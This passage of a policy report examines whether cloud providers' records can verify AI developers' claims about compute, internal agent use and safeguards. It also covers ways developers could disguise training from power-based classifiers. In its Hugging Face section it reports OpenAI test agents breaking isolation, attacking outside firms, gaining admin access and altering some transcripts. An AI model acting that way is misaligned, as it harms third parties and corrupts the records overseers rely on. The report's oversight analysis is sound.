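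*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) classifies work by a chip's power draw, without using the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it depends on memory speed and draws noticeably less power. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept just one in every 256 readings, which suggests that much cheaper sensors might be enough.

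This result is relevant to bare-metal rentals and confidential computing, because a provider could in principle fit such a sensor without touching anything the developer had installed or encrypted. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so their result does not show whether a provider could fit and guard sensors across tens of thousands.

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, all made by NVIDIA, whereas Anthropic and others also use Google's and Amazon's chips. They list serving many users at once, which is how developers handle customer traffic, as a gap in their tests. Neither team lists any reinforcement learning among its training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that classification could get harder as the technology changes, if training and inference become more alike. Baker and colleagues count classification only as a supplement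 to stronger forms of verification. That seems about right for cloud records too, since a classifier's result would be enough to justify questioning the developer but not to establish what the chips were used for.

### Disguised work

A developer might try to make training look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds of devising new disguises and then retraining the classifier. The final classifier was right about 92% of the time on average against a type of disguise it had not been trained on. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that was spread over several chips, because communication between the chips provided more evidence. Its worst result was 43%, against a disguise designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

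The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%. A developer would therefore need from about 1.4 times to more than three times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training, and the extra hours would appear on its bill. For three of the four methods, a classifier trained on the other three still detected the disguised training at least 99% of the time. The fourth method evaded detection more often, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule aimed at the weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

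Falsified readings are a different threat because they need not slow the work down in the same way. Whoever controls the software that reads a chip's counters could invent the numbers or replay old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware-backed readings would give more confidence that they came from the right chip. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider controls the layer beneath the customer's software, which makes such tampering harder.

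These experiments all concern hidden training. A developer that wanted to pass off internal inference as inference for customers would not need to change the computation, so it would not incur this penalty.

### Why purpose does not show

The readings from a chip depend on the calculation it performs. In inference, the calculation depends on the model, the length of the input and output, and how many requests the server handles together. It does not depend on who sent the request or what they will do with the answer. Suppose an engineer at the developer and an engineer at one of its customers each ask the same coding agent to fix a similar bug. Both requests run the same model on about the same amount of text, so they produce about the same readings, and an observer who has only those readings cannot tell which engineer sent which request.

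A classifier could perhaps learn to distinguish internal use from customer use if staff use a larger unreleased model or give their agents longer tasks than customers do. But training it would require examples labelled "internal" and "customer", and only the developer could supply reliable labels. The classifier would also go out of date when the developer released the model or customers started to set longer tasks, because it would be detecting the developer's current habits rather than internal use itself.

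Some servers may not divide cleanly into internal and customer use, because operators commonly process many requests in one batch to make better use of the chip. If a batch contains requests from both staff and customers, splitting the chip's time fairly between them requires a count of each group's requests or text. That count would be in the developer's server logs, not in the provider's telemetry.

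Reinforcement learning makes the category even harder to define. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The attempts are inference, and a developer can run them on one group of chips while updating the weights on another. A classifier that examines chips one at a time would then probably label the first group "inference". The work is internal because no customer receives the output, but it is part of building the next model rather than staff using a finished one.

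If an investigator subtracted customer traffic from a developer's total inference, the remainder would therefore include reinforcement learning as well as coding agents and research assistants. Network traffic might help to distinguish reinforcement learning from the rest. The chips that make the attempts need fresh copies of the weights as training goes on, so a provider might see large, regular transfers to them from the chips that train the model. A developer also copies weights to its servers when it releases a new version, but would rarely do so every few minutes.

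Cankaya reaches a similar view about treaties between rival states in the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, provide little information about whether a country follows detailed rules on how it uses AI, and considers running approved models for forbidden uses the hardest violation to catch. The paper proposes recording evidence of every forward pass, preferably linked to its input and output text, and letting inspectors check random samples in a secure facility. Such a system could reveal purpose because it captures content, which ordinary cloud records leave out.

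### Indirect clues

An investigator who can't see the content of the work can still look at how the developer has organised it. Separate accounts or clusters are the most useful clue, because if the developer runs its agents in one and its customer service in another, the billing records give an amount for each. These amounts are accurate only if the developer keeps to its own labels. Customer demand may fall at night, for example, and the developer could save money by lending the idle chips to researchers, whose use would then be recorded under the customer account. The records also don't show how use is split on servers that both groups share.

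Outside traffic can help show whether the labels are right. A cluster with almost no connection to the outside is unlikely to be serving the public, because it would have to receive requests from somewhere. The presence of outside traffic is weaker evidence that a cluster does serve the public, since internal coding agents may download software, read websites and call outside services all day. A public service can also look private if customers' requests pass through a gateway in another account before they reach the model. The volume of traffic is not much help either, because text that takes a lot of computing to produce amounts to very little data. Tracing which systems a cluster exchanges data with would be more informative, particularly whether it ever communicates with the gateway that customers use.

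Daily rhythms are another possible sign of internal use, though they may be unreliable. Employees in one city mostly work the same hours, so their requests should rise in the morning and fall in the evening, but a business product used in the same country would show much the same pattern. Agents that work through the night would also flatten the internal rhythm. Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August suggests that a large internal load need not follow office hours. A developer that runs internal jobs during quiet periods would further flatten the combined load from internal and customer use.

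An outage of the public service would provide clearer evidence. If customers could not reach a developer's models for two hours and one cluster stayed just as busy, that cluster was probably not serving customers. This inference fails if the developer moved spare chips to other work during the outage, or if only one of several routes to the models had gone down. Outages are also infrequent, and the provider would need to have kept detailed telemetry from that day.

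The provider could also ask customers what they are running. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which customers declare what they intend to run on large clusters, the provider checks the declarations with automated classification, and staff follow up where the result is doubtful. If a developer declares "inference for internal coding agents", classification can test whether the cluster is running inference, but not whether the inference is for internal coding agents. The declaration may still be worth collecting, because it commits the developer to a dated claim about particular machines, which an auditor with access to the server logs could later check.

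## When records corroborate or contradict a developer's account

Once a developer has reported figures, whether in a declaration to its cloud provider or a summary for a regulator, someone can compare them with the provider's records. A match may be strong evidence that the figures are right or almost no evidence, depending on how different the records would have looked if the figures had been wrong.

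A record *corroborates* an account if the record is more likely when the account is true than when it is false. The larger the ratio of the first probability to the second, the stronger the corroboration. A record is merely *consistent* with an account if it is possible when the account is true but about as likely when the account is false. It *contradicts* an account if it is impossible or very unlikely when the account is true.

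Suppose a developer states that it trained no model with more than 10^26 operations last quarter, and its provider's records show that it rented 500 H100s. Running at their peak rate for 90 days, those chips could perform 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold. If the developer has no other machines, it could not have trained such a model, so the records corroborate its statement about as strongly as evidence can. If the records instead showed 100,000 H100s, the developer could have trained such a model on them or used them for something else. The records would look much the same in either case, so they would not corroborate the statement.

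A cloud provider's records may rule out some errors in a developer's account but not others. If a developer reports running 30,000 agents, for example, the records might rule out a true number of 3 million but not one of 33,000. An investigator therefore has to decide how large an error would matter before asking whether the records rule it out.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers check their customers' declarations. They give the example of a developer that wants to show it trained several smaller models rather than one large one that might fall under stricter rules. The total number of operations could be the same in both cases, so it would be consistent with the developer's claim but would not corroborate it. The provider would also need evidence of how the work was arranged, such as when each job started and which machines exchanged data.

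### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider's record shows that a developer rented 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and the developer has no other machines. At their peak rate, the chips could perform 7.7 × 10^26 operations in that time. The provider puts their average utilisation at 35% to 45%, which gives a total of 2.7 to 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

The developer declares 1.5 × 10^26 operations for training, 0.9 × 10^26 for serving customers and 0.3 × 10^26 for internal use. These add up to 2.7 × 10^26, which is at the bottom of the provider's range, so the account is consistent with the provider's records.

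However, the record would also fit an account with much more internal use. If the training and customer figures are right and utilisation was 45%, internal use could have been about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, some 3.5 times the declared figure. The record therefore rules out internal use of 2 × 10^26, but it can't be used to distinguish 0.3 × 10^26 from 1.0 × 10^26. That limit also depends on the training and customer figures, which the developer supplied. If the customer figure is too high, the limit on internal use rises by the same amount.

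Better measurement would considerably narrow the possible range of internal use. Each percentage point of utilisation represents 7.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the declared internal use. If the provider could show that utilisation was between 35% and 36%, and the other two figures were accurate, internal use would be between about 0.29 and 0.37 × 10^26 operations. An auditor could check the customer figure against the developer's sales, since many customers pay by the amount of text they process, but sales would not account for free users.

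Now suppose the record shows 200,000 chips and the developer's declaration stays the same. At 35% utilisation, the chips would have performed 5.4 × 10^26 operations, which leaves at least 2.7 × 10^26 unexplained, as much again as the developer declared. If the provider measured the utilisation, its record contradicts the declared total but does not show what the excess was for. The developer might have trained another model, run far more internal agents or served more customers than it admitted.

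### The same example in chip-hours

The calculation so far applies the same utilisation range to all the work. But inference is often limited by memory, so it may perform fewer operations per chip-hour than training. If the provider based its 35% to 45% range on experience with training runs instead of measuring it, the conclusions could change completely.

Suppose training ran at 40% utilisation and inference at 10%. The chip-hours each use would need equal its declared operations divided by the operations a chip would perform in an hour at that utilisation.

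| Use | Declared operations | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.5 × 10^26 | 40% | 105 million |
| Serving customers | 0.9 × 10^26 | 10% | 253 million |
| Internal use | 0.3 × 10^26 | 10% | 84 million |
| Total | 2.7 × 10^26 | 17% on average | 442 million |

A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the developer could not have done all the work it declared. A fleet of 200,000 provides 432 million, which is within 3% of the amount needed. Changing only the assumption about inference has therefore reversed which record fits the developer's account and which contradicts it.

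The choice of unit also affects how large internal use looks. In the table, internal use makes up 11% of operations but 19% of chip-hours. A developer that wanted to play down its internal use could truthfully report the smaller percentage.

If a developer declared chip-hours as well as operations, its account would be easier to check, because chip-hours appear on the bill. Suppose the developer divides its 216 million chip-hours into 110 million for training, 75 million for customers, 25 million for internal use and 6 million idle. If the bill listed 432 million, half the hours would be missing from the declaration, and the developer could not use utilisation to explain the gap. But a bill for 216 million would match the declaration even if the developer had counted 20 million hours of internal work as customer service.

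### What follows from a contradiction

An inspector cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and notes that a failed check might come from deliberate evasion, a hardware fault or a mistake in the software that evaluates the evidence. Treating every fault as a violation will produce false alarms that make the arrangement unworkable, but if the inspector always accepts "malfunction" as an excuse, the checks will deter nobody. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

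A provider's compute records can differ from a developer's account for many innocent reasons. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, so the chips repeat work that the developer counted once. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a complication of compute accounting. The developer may also have left out small experiments, or its quarter may end on a different date from the provider's billing period. In the invented case of 200,000 chips, none of these seems likely to explain a gap of half the computing, though a gap of 3% would be unremarkable.

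Heim and colleagues propose that the provider ask its customer for an explanation, as a bank does when it sees a suspicious transaction. They also compare the process to selective tax audits, in which the authority checks only some taxpayers but everyone knows it could check them. Cankaya states the logic as a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Under California's act the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that rents 100,000 accelerators, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to its reputation.

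### Testing the claim of 30,000 agents

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents seems like a good one to check against cloud providers' records, because every agent needs a chip to run on. Neither CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* nor Mint reports how many chips the agents used, but the number can be roughly estimated.

If each agent produces 50 tokens a second without stopping, the agents would together produce 1.5 million tokens a second. If one accelerator serving many agents at once produces between 500 and 5,000 tokens a second, depending mostly on the size of the model and how many requests it processes together, the agents would need between 300 and 3,000 accelerators. Both rates are guesses, not Anthropic's figures.

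The number of decisions helps check the first assumption. If each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, as estimated earlier, it made one every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, that is 4,000 tokens per decision. A model that reasons at length could use that many, but the average is probably lower because agents also spend time waiting for programs to run. At 1,000 tokens per decision, the agents would need only 75 to 750 chips.

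Counting two other uses of chips would raise the estimate. Agents read far more text than they write, and reading also takes computation. The monitor that screens every action also needs chips if it is a model. If these uses tripled the upper estimate, the total would be 9,000 chips.

In the invented fleet of 100,000 chips, utilisation was uncertain by five percentage points either side of 40%. That margin is one-eighth of the total computation, or the output of 12,500 chips. The internal agents' computation would fall within it even if they used 9,000 chips. If they used 3,000 or fewer, the provider's estimate of total computation would look the same whether the developer had 30,000 agents, 60,000 or none. The record would therefore be consistent with Anthropic's claim but would not corroborate it.

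If the developer kept its agents on a separate cluster, the bill would show the exact number of chips. But at the assumed rates, 3,000 chips could run anywhere from 30,000 to 300,000 agents. The bill could still reveal a large exaggeration. A cluster of 20 chips could run at most 2,000 agents, so a claim of 30,000 would be hard to defend.

A capacity record may be more useful for testing an explanation than for counting agents. METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data, but providers' records could separately test whether training compute had grown faster. Records showing that it had not would give some support to AI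 as the cause, because that result is more likely if AI caused the speed-up than if extra chips did. They would not help test METR's estimate, which it presented as a guess, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A developer can misjudge what its own models are doing, and a provider's records may not show the mistake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out.

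The second record in this case came from the victim, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model was running it.

The number of agents was small for a large developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test it had approved. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 went on to join the attack. At the rates assumed above, 700 agents would need between 7 and 70 chips.

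A provider that metered every one of those chips would probably have noticed nothing. The agents were already part of an approved job, and an agent attacking another company uses much the same computation as one doing its assigned task. Chip-hours, power and utilisation would have looked about the same with or without the attack, so they were not evidence either way.

OpenAI itself had better evidence and did not act on it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. An internal team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. These warnings came from software that monitored the agents' actions, which is much more direct evidence of the problem than a count of chips.

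Network records might have been more useful. If a developer tells its provider that a cluster is isolated from the internet as a safeguard, traffic from that cluster to another company would contradict the claim. But the provider would have to be looking for such traffic, which few customers would expect today.

After an attack, a provider could also help identify the source, because it can usually match an internet address and a time to a customer's account. But the address may not lead directly to the source. OpenAI's agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, so an investigator tracing addresses could have reached an uninvolved firm first. OpenAI came forward within days in this case, but the provider's records would matter more if a developer stayed silent.

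The Record points out that the two companies' first accounts also differed materially on how the intrusion began. That difference alone did not show which account was incomplete.

METR also found in its investigation that the agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios. A developer's logs can therefore be wrong even if every employee is honest, because the models may have changed them. Records that the provider keeps on its own systems are harder for the models to reach, so they are valuable even when the developer is trusted.

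### How well each kind of record tests each claim

The table rates the three kinds of provider record against the five kinds of claim. The ratings apply when the investigator gets the records directly from the provider while they still exist.

| Kind of claim | Billing | Provisioning | Telemetry | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Good for total chip-hours, poor for the internal share | Good for the number of machines, poor for the internal share | Good for total computation if the provider measures utilisation, poor for the internal share | The developer's request logs, matched to the provider's totals |
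| Timing | Fair, because prepayment can separate the charge from the work | Good for changes in capacity, poor for agents on machines already running | Good for changes in activity, but providers may keep it only briefly | Logs that the developer cannot change later |
| Which model | None | None | Poor, though memory use may hint at a model's size | Attested records of the model that ran |
| Purpose | Poor, because it depends on the developer's accounts and tags | Poor, for the same reason | Fair for training against inference, poor for internal use against customer use | A sample of requests that an auditor can read |
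| Safeguards applied | None | None | Poor, except that network traffic can contradict a claim of isolation | Attested records of the monitoring software, and tests of how well it works |

The ratings fall from top to bottom, roughly as the claims move from hardware to people's intentions. Anthropic's statement that 6% of its research computing went to safety shows how much a reported share can depend on definitions. CNA reports that the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and so considered the figure conservative. Another developer could classify the same work differently and report a higher share, even though a provider's bill for the week would be the same in both cases.

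### Matching the developer's logs to the provider's totals

The developer's logs contain details that a provider lacks. A server that runs a model can record the time of each request, the account that sent it, the model version and the number of tokens. An investigator could trust these logs more if they accounted for all the hardware on the provider's bill.

The provider would give the auditor a list of every machine it assigned to the developer and the hours each one ran, and the auditor would ask the developer for logs covering those hours. Each hour should correspond to a training job, logged requests or a declared idle period. If the developer had left a whole platform out of its account, the machines running that platform would be on the provider's list but missing from the developer's logs.

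Working machine by machine matters because small gaps in the total can hide a lot of internal use. Suppose the logs account for 200 million of the 216 million chip-hours in the invented example. The missing 16 million are 7% of the total, but equal about 7,400 chips running for the full 90 days. At the rates assumed earlier, those chips could run between 74,000 and 740,000 agents. To notice 30,000 agents missing from the logs of a 100,000-chip fleet, an auditor would have to account for at least 97% of the hours, and possibly 99.7%.

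The logs also have to be plausible for the hardware. If they account for a full day of a machine's time but list only a few hundred tokens, the developer may have omitted requests or left the machine idle. Telemetry could help distinguish the two, because an idle chip uses much less power.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could do this matching. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to internal systems and data, which should include many of the logs. The list of machines would still have to come directly from the provider.

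Comparing totals tests whether the logs are complete, but not whether each entry is accurate. A developer could log every request but mislabel half of its internal agents as customers. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework, where inspectors have to check that declared uses of computing power are accurate and, separately, that known data centres have no undeclared uses.

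To check accuracy, an auditor could examine a random sample of entries, including the text of the requests. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only one in 10,000 were false, the chance would fall to 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find systematic mislabelling, but it is likely to miss something as rare as 700 misbehaving agents in a month of ordinary work.

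The developer must not be able to rewrite the logs once it knows which entries the inspector has picked. In Cankaya's scheme of random checks, devices on the network compute hashes of the data that machines exchange. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the signed hashes, while the developer keeps the records and has to produce those that match the hashes the inspector picks. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

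This design assumes that the inspector may face a government with advanced hacking skills. A domestic regulator overseeing a company could start with something simpler, such as requiring the developer to deposit a hash of its logs every day. The developer could still make false entries, but it would have to invent them that day, before it knew what anyone would ask.

Attested workload records would go further. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, so that an inspector could check which model ran and what code surrounded it. An inspector could also repeat a sample of the work on separate, trusted chips and check whether the results match the developer's records. But the same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input, depending on how the hardware carries out the calculation, so the inspector has to control or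 allow for that variation.

Baker and colleagues expect that developers or states could get round most of these technical methods until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most readily available options, although how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews would be particularly useful for establishing purpose. An attested record could prove that an unreleased model wrote a piece of code under a working monitor, but an auditor might still have to ask an engineer what the code was for.

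## How much of a developer's compute another firm records, and how independent that firm is

To match a developer's logs to its providers' lists of machines, an auditor needs lists that cover every machine the developer uses, and needs to trust the firms that supply them. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the largest developers rent from several providers at once and are starting to lease chips or run sites themselves, and because several providers own part of the developer whose use they record.

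### Who rents from whom

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its computing contracts because it had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* totals the contracts in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) at $782–807 billion, with terms running as late as 2036.

These figures change quickly. In late September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported from a confidential draft that Anthropic had committed $31.4 billion to Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The public version a month later listed $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for xAI. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that SpaceX owns the chips it rents out, and Technopolis News' *Amazon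 and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the suppliers' stakes in Anthropic.

OpenAI is a private company, so outsiders have to piece together its contracts from announcements and its partners' filings. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) covers Microsoft's quarterly report, and its *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) covers Oracle's statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) covers the Amazon deal. Reporter.gr's *WSJ* mentions a contract with Google, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* describes a Texas site that SoftBank's side owns and OpenAI designs. For Meta and Mistral, the rows below rely mainly on announcements and filings from 2025.

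| Developer | Provider | Size and dates | Who owns or runs the site | Equity tie | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of additional Azure services, agreed October 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft holds about 24% of OpenAI (September 2026) | Infobae |
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion over five years, from 2027 | Oracle | None known | Infobae, Reporter.gr |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years agreed February 2026 | Amazon | Amazon to invest up to $50 billion | The Decoder |
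| OpenAI | Google | Size not disclosed, agreed spring 2025 | Google | None known | Reporter.gr |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | 1 gigawatt in Milam County, Texas, announced January 2026 | SoftBank's side owns it, OpenAI controls the design | OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for Google's TPUs, on five-year leases | Not stated | Broadcom joined a $26 billion share purchase (November 2026) | Tom's Hardware, Technopolis News |
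| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | SpaceX | None known | Tom's Hardware, UA.News |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Google | 13.7% of Anthropic, non-voting | Tom's Hardware, Technopolis News |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, non-voting | Tom's Hardware, Technopolis News |
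| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Microsoft | Microsoft joined the same $26 billion purchase | Tom's Hardware, Technopolis News |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | Up to $44.6 billion into 2033, and about $41.3 billion into 2034 | Lambda leases its site; Nscale's not stated | None known | Tom's Hardware |
| Google | Mainly itself | No outside contract for its own machines | Google | Same company | Heim and colleagues |
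| Meta | Mainly itself | $27 billion campus in Louisiana, financed October 2025 | Funds run by Blue Owl 80%, Meta 20% | Joint owners of the campus | Meta's announcement |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion through 2031, agreed September 2025 | CoreWeave | None known | CoreWeave's filing |
| xAI | Mainly itself | No outside contract for its own machines | SpaceX | Same group | UA.News |
| Mistral | Mainly itself | First phase of 18,000 Nvidia systems, announced June 2025 | Mistral runs the systems, south of Paris | Nvidia holds a minority stake | Companies' announcement |

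No single supplier accounts for much more than a fifth of the total value of Anthropic's compute contracts. These shares are only a rough guide to how much of Anthropic's compute each supplier records, because the contracts cover future payments over different periods and because, as Tom's Hardware notes, Anthropic doesn't break down its capacity by chip.

A developer's compute suppliers are hard to list when it hasn't published a prospectus. Before Anthropic published one, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traced parts of the company's capacity through other companies' documents. These parts included a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky and a financing vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US markets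 regulator. An auditor who began with the best-known cloud providers could have missed all three.

### What a partial record can test

*Coverage* is the share of a developer's total compute that appears in a given provider's records. Suppose a developer has 250,000 chips and rents 100,000 of them, or 40%, from provider A. Those chips can supply at most 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the developer's internal use of A's machines cannot exceed that amount. This limit does not apply to the other 150,000 chips, which A may not know exist.

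A partial record can more easily disprove a developer's account than confirm it. If the developer reports 10 million chip-hours of internal use across the whole company, but provider A billed it for 30 million on a cluster the developer had declared internal, the reported figure is too low regardless of use on other machines. If A billed only 10 million, the report could be right, or the developer could have used another 50 million internally on other machines.

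A developer can also move work between sites. Suppose its agents use 30 million chip-hours at A in June, and in July it moves two-thirds of that work to its own site. A's July bill accurately shows 10 million chip-hours, but an official who saw only that bill would conclude that internal use had fallen by two-thirds, when it had not changed.

Anthropic can already shift work like this, and has ordinary cost reasons to do so. According to UA.News, it has built software that distributes its workloads across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which also makes it less dependent on any one supplier. In its prospectus, it describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

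Pooling several providers' records helps less than their combined share of the chips suggests. If providers B and C supply another 30% and 20% of the chips, the three firms together cover 90%, and the remaining 10% is 25,000 chips at the developer's own site. At 10 to 100 agents per chip, the rate assumed earlier for Anthropic's 30,000 agents, that site could run 250,000 to 2.5 million agents. The developer decides which work goes where, so it could run all its internal agents at that site, where no provider records them.

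Firms that supply a site, such as those that sold or leased the developer those 25,000 chips or that bill it for electricity, can help to close this gap. An auditor could use a list of deliveries from Nvidia or Broadcom to estimate the size of the developer's whole fleet, then check the providers' combined totals against that estimate. The auditor would need to adjust the estimate for chips that the developer had resold, broken or not yet installed, and for chips that it had received through an intermediary.

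Supply records contain much less detail than cloud records. A leasing company needs to know how many chips it delivered and what rent is due, but it doesn't need to record hours of use. Under the Anthropic Direct plan, partners will provide the buildings, power and day-to-day operation of data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The records may then be split, with the landlord holding the power readings, the lessor holding the list of chips, and only Anthropic holding the record of which jobs ran.

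Ordinary cloud contracts are moving in a similar direction. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reports that Oracle's order backlog grew by $26 billion in one quarter, and that the vast majority of its contracts that quarter involved prepayment, customer-supplied hardware, or something similar. Oracle may have less reason to meter each chip when the customer owns the hardware.

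### Four tests of independence

Independence matters because a firm that copies the developer's figures, or would change its own to protect the developer, will have records that agree with the developer's account even if that account is false.

Four questions help show how independent a record-keeper is, given here with the labels used in the table. Does it write the record itself, from its own measurements (authorship)? Would it be just as well off if people didn't believe the developer's account (interest)? Could it lose the developer's business without serious harm (dependence)? Would it face a penalty if the record were false (liability)?

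| Record-keeper | Authorship | Interest | Dependence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for its own AI work | Fails, since developer and provider are one company | Fails | Fails | Only for Google's own statements |
| Microsoft or Amazon, as investor and provider | Passes for bills and assignments of machines | Fails, because of large stakes | Partly passes, since each has many other customers | Passes for bills that feed its accounts |
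| Oracle, for OpenAI | Passes for the same records | Partly passes, with no known stake but a need for OpenAI to prosper | Fails | Passes for bills that feed its accounts |
| A developer that owns its data centres, such as xAI | Fails, apart from suppliers' records | Fails | Fails | Only for its own statements |

The customer and the provider have opposed interests in an ordinary cloud bill, so the customer checks that charges aren't too high and the provider checks that they aren't too low. Google may meter its own staff's use of Gemini, its main AI model, as carefully as it meters a customer's machines, but no outside customer pays for that use or has a reason to check the record. When one Google department charges another, the charge does not appear in the group's published accounts.

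Amazon bills Anthropic, but it also owns Anthropic shares and would lose money if damage to Anthropic's reputation lowered their price. Each $1 change in the share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A scandal that cut that price by 10% would cost Amazon about $18 billion on paper. By comparison, Anthropic must spend at least $11 billion a year with Amazon on average. Amazon's shares carry no votes, which limits its control over Anthropic, but it still has a financial interest in the share price.

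Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their own customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11% of its sales. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft's quarterly revenue from Xbox. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, but it would care about the loss. It did not disclose how much of the $10 billion was for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue, so outsiders cannot work out even OpenAI's total Azure bill from Microsoft's accounts.

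Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, gives it a reason to check whether OpenAI is mislabelling paid work as internal use, since Microsoft could lose money if it were. A regulator would worry more about OpenAI mislabelling internal use as serving customers, and the revenue share gives Microsoft no similar reason to object to that.

Oracle has a different problem, its financial dependence on OpenAI. Their contract averages $60 billion a year, more than the roughly $57 billion of revenue Oracle earned in its 2025 financial year. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* describes investors' concern about Oracle's growing exposure to OpenAI and the capital it needs to build the data centres. In November 2026, Oracle raised about $10 billion in shares and another $10 billion in debt. An Oracle manager certifying a figure that could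 put OpenAI in breach of the law would know that much of Oracle's expansion depended on OpenAI's payments.

A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider keeping records of its compute, only suppliers such as the electricity company and the chip seller. If it rents spare capacity to a competitor, it keeps outside records of that competitor's compute. SpaceX, for example, keeps its own records of how many machines Anthropic rents, and it might benefit through xAI if Anthropic's account looked false.

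An auditor needs to consider whether a provider would benefit from supporting or contradicting the developer's account. Amazon has reason to protect Anthropic, so its records would be unusually convincing if they contradicted Anthropic's account and less convincing if they agreed with it. SpaceX may have the opposite interest, although it also earns a great deal from Anthropic. Google's interest is harder to judge because it is both a large shareholder in Anthropic and a direct rival.

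According to CNA, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

### What the FTC found

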